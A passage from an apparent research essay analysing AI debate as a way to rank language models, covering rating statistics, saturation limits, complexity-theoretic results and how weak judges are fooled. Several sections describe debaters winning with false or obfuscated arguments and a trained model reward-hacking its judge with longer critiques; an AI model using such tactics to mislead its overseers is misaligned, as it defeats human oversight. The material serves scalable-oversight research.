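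DeepSeek V3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank by 6% under Bradley-Terry and 11% under TrueSkill, so this test doesn't show that TrueSkill is more stable. Holding the average rating of the eleven reference models constant would have removed most of the movement. Another option is to fix one model's rating, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a common practice.

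The published Bradley-Terry points aren't ordinary Elo points either. DeepSeek V3 is 948 points above Mistral 7B, which under the usual Elo formula would mean winning 99.6% of their debates. That formula also implies about 890 wins for DeepSeek V3 in the tournament, but it won 759. Replacing the 10 in the formula with *e* (about 2.718) gives exactly 759 wins. DeepSeek V3's lead over Mistral 7B is therefore about 412 ordinary Elo points, or a win rate of 91%.

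*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared rating methods on a larger scale, using almost 245,000 human votes on chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena's ranking was then known. Elo predicted unseen results more accurately than Bradley-Terry, scoring 0.90 against 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bradley-Terry more often kept the order within groups of three models, in 77% of cases against 68% for Elo, but it overrated GPT-4 Turbo, a dominant model that had won about three times as often as it lost.

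The methods predicted almost equally accurately on a second set of votes, in which all the models had played about equally often. A complete debate tournament is balanced in the same way, so the choice of method should matter less there.

### Ties and cycles

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. Many rankings count a tie as half a win for each side, so two models get equal ratings whether they tied 100 debates or won 50 each. The difference matters for detecting saturation because 100 ties suggest that the judge couldn't separate the debaters, while 50 wins each may mean that each model was better on different questions.

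Other methods estimate the chance of a tie separately. Ameli and colleagues describe one in which the judge declares a tie whenever the difference between two models falls below a threshold. They found that two standard methods of this kind had errors of more than 10% in predicting ties in Chatbot Arena. Letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair greatly improved the fit. Cao and Zhao's format avoids ties by giving undecided debates to Pro. If the judge can't tell two models apart, each wins once after they swap sides, and the record doesn't show that the verdicts were arbitrary.

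A single number per model cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) notes that rock, paper and scissors would all get the same Elo rating, which predicts an even contest between rock and paper. It also gives a real example from Go, with two versions of the program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | With extra numbers |
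|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extended method that gives each player two more numbers to capture who does unusually well against whom. It predicts results better, but *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that it doesn't by itself provide a way to rate the players.

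Cycles were hardly a problem in Cao and Zhao's main tournament, but Bertrand and colleagues show that a rating can get the order wrong even without a cycle. Suppose model P beats each of Q and R in 55 of 100 debates, while Q beats R in 95 of 100. P has a winning record against both, so it should come first. Yet Q has 140 wins and P only 110, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts Q about 77 points above P. The fit predicts that Q will win 61% of its debates with P, but Q won 45%.

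Bertrand and colleagues solve this by giving each player a consistency score as well as a strength score. A consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and nearly always loses to stronger ones. In the example, P would be strong but inconsistent. With both scores, the method ranks P and Q correctly, but readers have to interpret two scores instead of one.

The mix of models in the pool can make such errors worse. If the organisers add an exact copy of R, Q gets another 95 wins and P only another 55. Q's lead over P then grows from 77 points to about 145, although nothing has changed between P and Q. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies of a beaten opponent can inflate a rating in this way, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) finds that the copies need not be exact. Debate pools may well contain near-copies, because companies release models in families.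 Four of the eleven models in Cao and Zhao's main tournament came from Mistral.

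## Whether a better way to debate always exists

Ratings keep rising only as long as new models beat the old ones, and a new model needs a better way of debating to beat the leader. If the organisers keep the judge, the questions and the length limit the same, there is a best way of debating. Advocates of debate expect ratings to keep rising indefinitely because any leader can lose to a stronger opponent, but this assumes that a better way of debating always exists.

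### Debate as a finite game

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for every situation that could arise. For a debater, it covers what to write on each question, on each side, after anything the opponent might have written. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define a debate as a game in which each player has a finite set of strategies, a verifier turns the exchange into a payoff, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Debate-based scoring fits this description on four premises:

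1. The judge stays the same. It may be unpredictable, but a given transcript always gives Pro the same chance of winning.
2. The question set stays the same.
3. Each debate has a length limit.
4. Each debate has exactly one winner.

The length limit makes the game finite, so one can reason backwards from the end, even though no computer could list every possible transcript. With ten speeches of up to 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^23,500 of them.

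The last speaker has finitely many things to say, and at least one of them gives the best chance of persuading the judge. The previous speaker can therefore work out how the debate would end after each possible speech, and choose accordingly. Repeating this reasoning back to the opening speech gives an optimal strategy for each side. It also gives each question a value *v*, Pro's chance of winning when both sides play optimally.

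A model that plays optimally wins at least a share *v* of its debates as Pro and at least 1 − *v* as Con against any opponent, so it averages at least half when the two models swap sides. Two optimal models each win exactly half of their debates against each other, and no later model can expect to win more than half against either of them.

Adding a stronger model to the pool doesn't remove this limit, because the game stays the same. Models below the optimum will find the new opponent harder to beat, but a model that has reached the optimum will still win at least half of its debates against it.

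The argument proves that a limit exists but doesn't show how far above present models it is. Go is also finite, yet Go programs kept improving long after they surpassed the best human players. Irving and colleagues assume that no practical system can achieve optimal play in debate. Debate scores could still saturate well before that point, because models only have to get close enough to optimal play that the remaining differences rarely change a verdict.

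Organisers can also drop one of the premises by using a new judge or a new set of questions. This creates a new game, which may have a higher limit. But people already replace saturated exams with new ones, so debate has no special advantage here.

### Counting to 21

In a very small game, we can watch players reach the limit. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses one called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins.

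The winning strategy can be found by working backwards. A player who says 16 will win, because the opponent can only reach 17, 18, 19 or 20, and the player can reach 21 from any of these. Likewise, saying 11 guarantees 16, saying 6 guarantees 11, and saying 1 guarantees 6. So the first player should open with 1 and then answer every addition of *k* with 5 − *k*.

If both players know this, the first to move always wins, so each wins half the games when they take turns going first. Even against an opponent who moves at random, a perfect player's advantage has a limit. The perfect player wins every game when it moves first. When it moves second, it loses only if the random player happens to say 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, a one in 1,024 chance. It therefore wins 2,047 of every 2,048 games on average, which gives it a lead of about 1,324 Elo points that no player, however intelligent, could exceed.

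Two perfect players may still get different results against weak opponents. When the opponent opens with 1, a perfect player has no winning reply, but it can choose the reply that this opponent is most likely to mishandle. Two players who always split the games they play against each other could therefore get different ratings. The rating would measure their skill at getting opponents to make mistakes, which also has a maximum against any given opponent.

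Engels and colleagues described the game's rules to various language models, had each write a program to play it, and played the programs against each other. They used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena as a rough measure of general ability. Ratings in the game were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the optimal strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit this pattern, possibly because Chatbot Arena ratings reflect how much people like a model's answers as well as how intelligent the model is.

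The pattern matches a formula that Engels and colleagues propose for games in general. If *g* is a model's general ability, its rating in a particular game is

- *E*₁ when *g* is at or below *g*₁,
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂,
- *E*₂ when *g* is at or above *g*₂,

where *α* = (*E*₂ − *E*₁)/(*g*₂ − *g*₁). On the lower plateau, players can't play the game at all, like toddlers at chess. On the upper plateau, they have nothing left to learn, like two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, who always tie. The straight line in between is a simplification.

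The measurement range runs from *g*₁ to *g*₂, and *α* affects the resolution. If two models differ by 100 points in general ability and *α* is 1, the better one wins 64% of their games, and the organisers need about 45 games to show a reliable difference. If *α* is 0.5, the better one wins 57%, and they need about 185.

Engels and colleagues don't assume that every set of results includes an upper plateau. For each game, they use a statistical criterion to choose between a straight line and a curve that levels off. A rising line therefore shows only that the models tested so far are below *g*₂. Scores on a fixed exam also rise until they run out of room. (In their own debate experiment, where the judge was the debaters' opponent, the debaters' ratings hardly rose at all.)

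### Larger games

Debate leaves far more room for skill than Counting-to-21, so chess may be a better comparison. Strong chess players draw more often than weak ones, and most experts believe perfect play would end in a draw, though nobody has proved it. As draws become more common, the leading programs' scores against each other move towards 50%, and the rating gaps between them shrink even if one program still calculates further ahead than another.

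To reduce draws, organisers of computer chess matches often start games from unbalanced openings and have the programs play each opening from both sides. A debate question that favours one side works the same way, unless the imbalance is so large that the favoured side wins both times and each model wins once. In Cao and Zhao's format, that result is the equivalent of a draw.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) use the shape of a spinning top to describe how the variety of playing styles in a game changes with strength. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of strategies of similar strength that beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, widest in the middle, and narrower again towards the strongest strategies.

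To test this, they built about 1,000 players for each of several games. They varied how far ahead search programs looked and included some programs designed to lose. Games that people play for fun, such as Connect Four, had the predicted shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycles among players of middling strength.

If debate has the shape of a spinning top, whose width measures variety, a single rating should describe the strongest models better than the middling ones. That would make the ranking of the strongest models more trustworthy, but it wouldn't extend the ranking, because the spinning top's height is finite.

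Czarnecki and colleagues didn't test debate, and some games have a different shape. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops between several battlefields, and the strongest players have to mix more and more strategies to avoid being predictable. Debate could resemble Blotto if success depended on an unexpected line of attack. That seems less likely when the debaters take turns and each can read and answer the previous speech.

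### Truth or persuasion

Debate scoring faces a dilemma when questions have a correct answer. The argument below is derived from the tournament's rules, and no experiment has tested it directly.

The truth may win when both debaters are skilled, as Irving and colleagues hoped. If so, every skilled model wins as Pro and loses as Con. In Cao and Zhao's main tournament, all eleven models would score 500 out of 1,000, and so would any better models that replaced them, so the test would be saturated. Counting only the debates won as Pro wouldn't help, because every model would win all of those.

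If skilled models can instead win with false answers, scores can keep distinguishing between the best models, but they would measure persuasion rather than reasoning.

Below this level of skill, a win for a false answer can be legitimate. If Pro gives a bad reason for a correct answer, Con deserves credit for exposing it. Debate can therefore measure reasoning among models that sometimes argue badly for the truth. But as models improve, Pro makes fewer of these mistakes, so Con has fewer chances to win honestly.

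Irving and colleagues tested debate near the limit of skill, using a game between two programs. Both programs had the image of a handwritten digit, and a judge without the image had to decide which digit it was. One program named the true digit and the other named a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, six in total. Before each move, the programs searched 10,000 lines of play, which made their moves close to optimal.

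The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar had nine false digits to choose from. If two such programs swapped sides, each would win 88.9% of the time when honest and 11.1% when lying, for an average of 50%. The successful lies exploited weaknesses in the judge, which could easily be led to classify a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. So the image and the judge's weaknesses decided nearly every game, and better play could hardly change the score.

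The dilemma is a matter of degree, because the truth may give a debater an advantage without guaranteeing a win. Suppose defending the correct answer is worth a fixed number of rating points, and one model is rated 200 points higher than another.

| Advantage of the truth | Better model's win rate defending the truth | Attacking it | Average | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 76% | 76% | 200 |
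| 200 points | 91% | 50% | 70% | 151 |
| 400 points | 97% | 24% | 60% | 74 |
| 800 points | 99.7% | 3% | 51% | 10 |

The difference between the models is the same in every row. Detecting it would take about ten debates if the truth had no advantage, but with an advantage of 800 points it would take more than 300, even if the organisers analysed the two roles separately. If the advantage keeps growing as debaters improve, the ranking gradually becomes less sensitive to differences between models.

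*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provides some evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement, which suggests that skill helps judges find the truth because the debaters face an opponent.

In Cao and Zhao's tournament, by contrast, the official answer won 52 of 100 debates between the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. That corresponds to an advantage of only 14 points, though ambiguous questions may have hidden a larger one. Mistral 7B won just 10% of its debates as Pro against DeepSeek V3, so these models were clearly far from the point where the truth always wins. Their scores were more likely to reflect persuasion than to saturate because the truth always won.

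### Possible ways out

Organisers could switch to harder questions. Defending the correct answer against every attack would then take more skill, so the best models would reach a tie later. But somebody still has to know the official answers, and if the questions get too hard for the judge, arguing for the correct answer no longer gives a model an advantage.

Models could also debate motions with no correct answer, such as "Cities should ban private cars", so that the truth can't decide the result in advance. But the finite-game argument still applies, because each motion has some value *v* with a given judge, and two optimal debaters would still split their debates. Such a tournament measures how well models convince that judge, which may be worth knowing but isn't the reasoning ability that Cao and Zhao set out to measure.

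Each extra speech in a debate multiplies the number of possible transcripts and gives a weaker model another chance to make a mistake. It also lets the side defending the truth reply again, so the advantage of arguing for the truth may grow as well. Irving and colleagues argue that in a debate that works, further statements eventually stop changing the judge's mind. Extra rounds after that point wouldn't improve the ranking. Cao and Zhao stopped at five rounds partly because earlier studies had found diminishing returns in longer debates.

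If each debater has a document that the other can't see, as poker players have their own cards, neither can find the best strategy just by reasoning backwards from the end of the debate. The best strategy may involve chance, such as bluffing some of the time. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has optimal strategies if players can use chance. So hidden information can make debate harder to master, but it can't remove the limit on how well debate can be played.

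Irving and colleagues suggest hiding information from the judge instead, by giving both debaters a source that the judge can't see. This is meant to imitate debaters who are smarter than their judge, before such debaters exist. The original backward reasoning still applies because the debaters know everything about each other's position.

The debaters could also choose their own answers, as in the original debate game, where both may give the same answer. This suits supervision because it doesn't train either model to defend a falsehood, but it would be a poor way to rank models that know the correct answer, since they would have little to disagree about.

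### What complexity theory adds

The best reason to think that the limit could be high, even with a weak judge, comes from complexity theory, which groups problems into classes. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

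Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can reach the correct answer if both debaters play optimally. Without debaters, the judge can settle only problems in P. With a single debater who proposes solutions to check, the judge can settle problems in NP. Each further speech lets the judge settle a wider class of problems, and this class reaches PSPACE if the number of speeches can grow with the size of the question.

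The main example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until only one number is left.

| Range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 |
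| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up at each step and that 15 isn't prime. The same procedure would settle a dispute about how many primes there are below 2^100 in 100 steps, although no judge could count those primes. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge doesn't need to read the whole transcript. For any problem that debate can decide, the number of places to check grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of checks.

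These theorems describe which questions a judge can settle when both debaters play optimally. In that case, the side each debater is assigned decides the debate. If Alice and Bob can both count primes correctly, whoever has to defend the wrong total loses, so they tie after swapping sides. How finely a judge can rank models depends on how they perform when they play less than optimally, which the theorems don't cover.

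Games show that a weak judge needn't mean a low limit on the skill a contest can measure. An amateur who can check the rules and count the score can referee a game of Go between players of any strength. Counting-to-21 is even easier to referee, but it leaves hardly any room for skill because players have so little to work out. In both games, however, the rules put the winner beyond dispute, and most arguments in ordinary language have no such rules.

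The 2018 theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial work, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. People make only a fixed number of judgements, however long the computation is. To check a long legal contract, for example, a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences. This works only if the models can write out their reasoning in steps that a person could, in principle, verify through careful analysis.

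That makes debate more practical for supervision, but it may also make debate stop distinguishing between models at a lower level of ability. Once two models can both do the work required of the honest side, extra ability doesn't help either of them defend a false answer, so they tie. Under the original theorem, they might have needed vastly more computation to reach that point. This conclusion again follows from the rules, and real debates may be far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

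### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can win only if he knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. A dishonest debater can sometimes divide a problem so that the opponent can't tell which part is wrong.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, but Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number *X* and argues that there is no prime factor below *X*, and none from *X* to the square root of the 600-digit number. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but finding out which one could be as hard as factoring the number. If Alice keeps splitting her argument this way and Bob has to guess each time, his chance of following the flaw through ten splits is 1 in 1,024.

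Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that it arose naturally in those experiments, and they think some forms of debate may tend to produce it.

Requiring the debaters to write out their arguments in full would avoid the problem, but this often isn't feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a chain of reasoning that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be far too long to produce in a form a human can judge. The debaters can therefore explore only a small part of it, and a flaw in the rest can go unnoticed.

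Obfuscation can prevent the debater defending the truth from winning every time, even when both debaters are skilled. Rankings might then still separate models that would otherwise tie. But a model could raise its score by making false arguments whose flaws its opponents can't find, a skill no one would want to reward. And if neither model can find the flaws in the other's arguments, the judge has little basis for choosing between them.

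Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a reply called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. He doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the factoring example, Bob could give each claim a 50% chance. Alice can't show that either estimate is wrong without knowing more about the factors than Bob does, so she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with not much more computation than the prover uses.

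The new rules make the honest prover's task harder, because Bob can cast doubt on many steps at once. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A programmer defending a piece of code, for example, would need enough tests that the case for the code didn't depend on any single one. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, because it can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

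However, prover-estimator debate still doesn't rank the models. When a stable argument exists and both models are capable enough to use it, the honest side wins in either role, so the models tie after swapping sides. When only unstable arguments exist, the estimator wins even if the prover's claim is true, so the models also tie after swapping roles.

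## Whether a weaker judge can still tell stronger debaters apart

A debate affects a model's score only through the judge's verdict. If the judge finds two unequal models equally convincing, the models tie, as C and D did in the invented example of four models, and no rating method can recover the difference. A debate test therefore can't measure improvements beyond the level at which its judge stops noticing them.

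Moniri and colleagues are less worried about the judge, arguing that because the game is symmetric, the evaluation is "fair regardless of the strength or weakness of the judge model". A judge that picks winners at random is fair in this sense, but it gives every model the same score on average, so it can't tell stronger debaters from weaker ones. Symmetry also protects only against a preference for one position, such as speaking first. Swapping positions doesn't remove a preference for long speeches or for the way one company's models write, because that preference follows the model.

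A judge's ability to tell debaters apart usually declines gradually as they move further beyond its level. The judge perceives less of the difference between them, and each halving of the perceived gap roughly quadruples the number of debates needed to confirm it. Ranking the debaters therefore takes many more debates before it becomes impossible.

### Seven judges, four debaters

Cao and Zhao tested how much the judge matters by running one tournament under seven different judges. The debaters were four models from their main experiment. Each of the six pairs debated 50 questions twice, which makes 600 debates per judge and 300 per debater. Two of the judges were the original Llama 3.1 8B and a version that Cao and Zhao had trained on the test questions.

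| Judge | Judge's exam score | Mistral Large wins | GPT-4o mini wins | Mixtral 8×7B wins | Mistral 7B wins | Elo gap, Mistral Large to Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 | 370 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 | 300 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 202 | 190 | 127 | 81 | 230 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 209 | 176 | 122 | 93 | 220 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the test | 82% | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 | 90 |
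| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 | 0 |

The gaps in the last column come from a Bradley-Terry fit to the win counts, rounded to the nearest ten points.

Six of the seven judges put the debaters in the same order, and Cao and Zhao conclude that the ranking is fairly robust. But the gaps between debaters vary a great deal from judge to judge. Mistral Large won 172 more debates than Mistral 7B with GPT-4o mini as judge, but only 40 more with Llama 3.1 8B. By the formula for judge errors, Llama's results look like GPT-4o mini's with about 40% of the verdicts reversed at random, where 50% would leave no information.

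Even the judges' agreement on the order is partly luck. When two models have 300 debates each, one has to lead the other by roughly 25 to 28 wins before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Mistral Large's lead over GPT-4o mini was that large under only two judges, GPT-4o mini (41 wins) and Mistral Large itself (33). It was 24 under GPT-4o, 12 under Mixtral, 5 under Llama and 2 under the trained Llama. The last three judges could easily have ranked the two models the other way round. If the five-win lead under Llama reflects a real preference, confirming it would take about 30 times as many debates.

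Mistral 7B failed because it kept giving its verdicts in the wrong format. The system awarded those debates to Pro by default, so the models tied after swapping sides. Cao and Zhao conclude that Mistral 7B doesn't follow instructions well enough to be a judge. However, a judge that used the right format but could never pick a winner would have produced the same table, because Pro also wins undecided debates. Unless organisers record how often verdicts default, they can't tell a formatting fault from an inability to judge the debates. Occasional defaults could also explain part of Llama's narrow spread.

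Exam scores were a poor guide to judging ability. Mixtral 8×7B scored 12 points lower on the exam than Llama 3.1 8B but spread the debaters about three times as far apart. The exam had only 50 questions, too few to establish that Llama is better at answering such questions. But the trained Llama had the highest score of all, 82%, and its spread was almost as narrow as the original's, so memorising the answers did little to improve how it judged arguments. A wide spread doesn't prove that a judge is good, because one that always picked the longer speech might also spread the debaters widely.

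None of the four debaters was much stronger than every judge. The best, Mistral Large, scored 70% on the exam, slightly less than GPT-4o. To support the claim about weak judges, a judge would have to tell apart two debaters that are both stronger than itself. Mixtral and the two Llamas judged such a pair, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini, and none of them found a reliable difference.

The main tournament, judged by GPT-4o, provides better evidence. GPT-4o ranked four models above itself and still gave 123 more wins to DeepSeek V3 than to Mistral Large. But those four models were at most a little stronger than the judge, and two of them, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had lower exam scores than GPT-4o.

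### Judge accuracy and the ranking of debaters

Most research on weak judges measures accuracy, which doesn't show whether a judge can rank debaters. Perfect accuracy would make ranking impossible, because the correct side would win every debate and any two models would tie once they swapped sides.

Khan and colleagues measured both accuracy and ranking. Their debates were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Without a debate, model judges picked the correct one of two answers 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%.

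To study ranking, Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of varying skill from four models. Many debaters wrote several versions of each argument and used the one that another model predicted the judge would find most persuasive. The team first used GPT-4-Turbo to judge the matches, then reran them with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Stronger judges were more accurate and produced a wider range of debater ratings. This is direct evidence that the judge affects resolution, and it fits the seven-judge experiment. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the range would have to shrink again as accuracy approached 100%.

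These judges lacked information, which is different from lacking the ability to follow an argument. A verified quotation gives even a weak judge evidence it can rely on. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. They also read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer. In early 2024, then, the debaters' skill limited accuracy more than the judges' skill did.

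In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested four judges on nine question sets, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both debaters. On many of the questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. When only the debaters could see a source text, debate made every judge more accurate except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On "closed" questions, which have no hidden text, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. Gemma 7B was more accurate without the debate, and so was Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

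Kenton and colleagues mainly studied accuracy, but they also rated five debaters against each other, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. The ratings were closer together on closed questions than on questions with a hidden text. They suggest this is because the judge depends less on the debaters' arguments when it can assess the question itself. They also found that the truth was easier to defend, particularly on closed questions, which would also bring the ratings closer together. Both explanations matter for debate-based scoring because exam questions like those in Cao and Zhao's tournament are closed.

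One of the five debaters was Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four drafts. It appeared to earn a higher rating than ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests the judge could tell the two apart by how persuasive they were. But debates between best-of-four debaters didn't make the judge significantly more accurate.

### Newer judges and wider gaps

More recent experiments have tested judges that are much weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles about coloured grids. One model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. On the puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% on its own, judged solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%.

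Elasky and colleagues scored judges by averaging how well they recognised correct solutions and how well they recognised incorrect ones, so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, including the one with Gemini, letting the judge hear from a critic as well as the proposer raised this average by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

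Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With a critic, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B mostly summarised. It carried out its own checks in 16–31% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with 67–82% without a critic. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

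These results measure accuracy and don't rank the debaters, but they suggest why a capable judge might rank them badly. A judge that checks claims can reward a debater for finding a real mistake, while one that only summarises can do little more than compare how the two sides sound. Longer debates may not help much. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not it read the rebuttals that followed the opening statements.

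In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued both sides of disputed claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debates and 70.1% afterwards. AI judges were right 69.8% of the time with no special instructions and 78.5% when imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. The same model played both debaters, so this experiment also measured judges' accuracy and couldn't rank debaters. But the results suggest that changing the judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the model, so organisers need to keep the instructions fixed too.

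*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with people on a task closer to ranking. Twenty-three models rated 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech for an earlier IBM project. The speeches came from human experts, from IBM's debating system Project Debater, and from several cruder systems, including one based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

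Larger models ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as people did. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse, and so did some advanced ones, such as OpenAI's o3. Alibaba's Qwen-72B agreed with individual human raters more than the raters agreed with each other. But the strong judges scored machine-written speeches much lower than people did. Qwen-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them.

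Sternlicht and colleagues measured how closely models agreed with people when rating single speeches. Their results show that large models can order arguments across a wide range of quality, though the study didn't measure accuracy or rank debaters who answer each other. When GPT-4.1 wrote 152 new speeches, all five of the selected judges rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so the judges' ratings can't be checked at the top of the range. The judges included models from Anthropic and Meta, so a preference for their own writing can't be the whole explanation. They may have recognised better arguments or merely preferred a polished style that many models share.

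### When bias decides the winner

AI judges have several known biases. They may favour speeches that appear in a certain place in the transcript, are longer, are written in a fluent style, or come from their own model family. These biases may hardly affect a debate between a strong model and a weak one, but they become important when the judge can't see much difference in substance.

Suppose model E is 100 rating points better at reasoning than model F, but both argue so far above the judge's level that it perceives only 20 points of the difference. The judge also prefers F's style, which adds 60 points to F's apparent rating. F then appears to be 40 points ahead and wins 56% of their debates. After about 300 debates, the organisers would have a statistically significant result that ranks the wrong model first. More debates average out the judge's random errors but not its bias, so they make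 a biased result look more certain. If E were 300 points better and the judge perceived all of it, the same bias would only reduce E's lead to 240.

Judges that share a bias will agree with each other, so identical rankings from six judges can't rule out a shared bias. The ratings of E and F wouldn't reveal it either.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than when answering questions directly. Running each debate twice with the positions swapped cancels the advantage, but the models tie whenever position decides both debates.

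Length is harder to handle because debaters can exploit it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to win arguments about mathematics problems before a fixed, weaker judge. The model alternated between solving problems and criticising solutions. In early trials, the critic's speeches grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge preferred longer speeches.

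If the critic always won in a ranking tournament, every pair of models would tie after swapping roles. Cao and Zhao didn't train their reference models to win debates, so they didn't test how their judges would hold up against such training. A popular debate ranking would give companies a reason to train their models against the ranking's judge or a similar one.

Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words solved the problem, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable during training as they were at the start. Without a critic, the verdicts became less and less reliable as the model learned to get wrong solutions past the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for the difference. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics did exploit the judge with spurious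 objections.

This is encouraging for supervision, but the experiment measured the judge's accuracy with a single model in both roles, so it doesn't show that the judge could have ranked different models. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the word limit keeps the critic from explaining a point fully, even when more detail would help the judge. For a ranking, the limit therefore removes an unwanted way of winning but also gives strong debaters less room to show what they can do.

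The evidence that judges prefer text from their own model family is weaker. In the 2024 experiments, two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues speculate that this preference was the reason. Cao and Zhao's seven-judge results show no clear sign of it. GPT-4o mini won 192 debates when it judged itself and 191 when GPT-4o was the judge. It won only 176 when Mistral Large was the judge, but a difference of that size could be chance rather than a preference for Mistral's models. Mixtral, another Mistral model, gave GPT-4o mini 190 wins.

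### Panels, stronger judges and new judges

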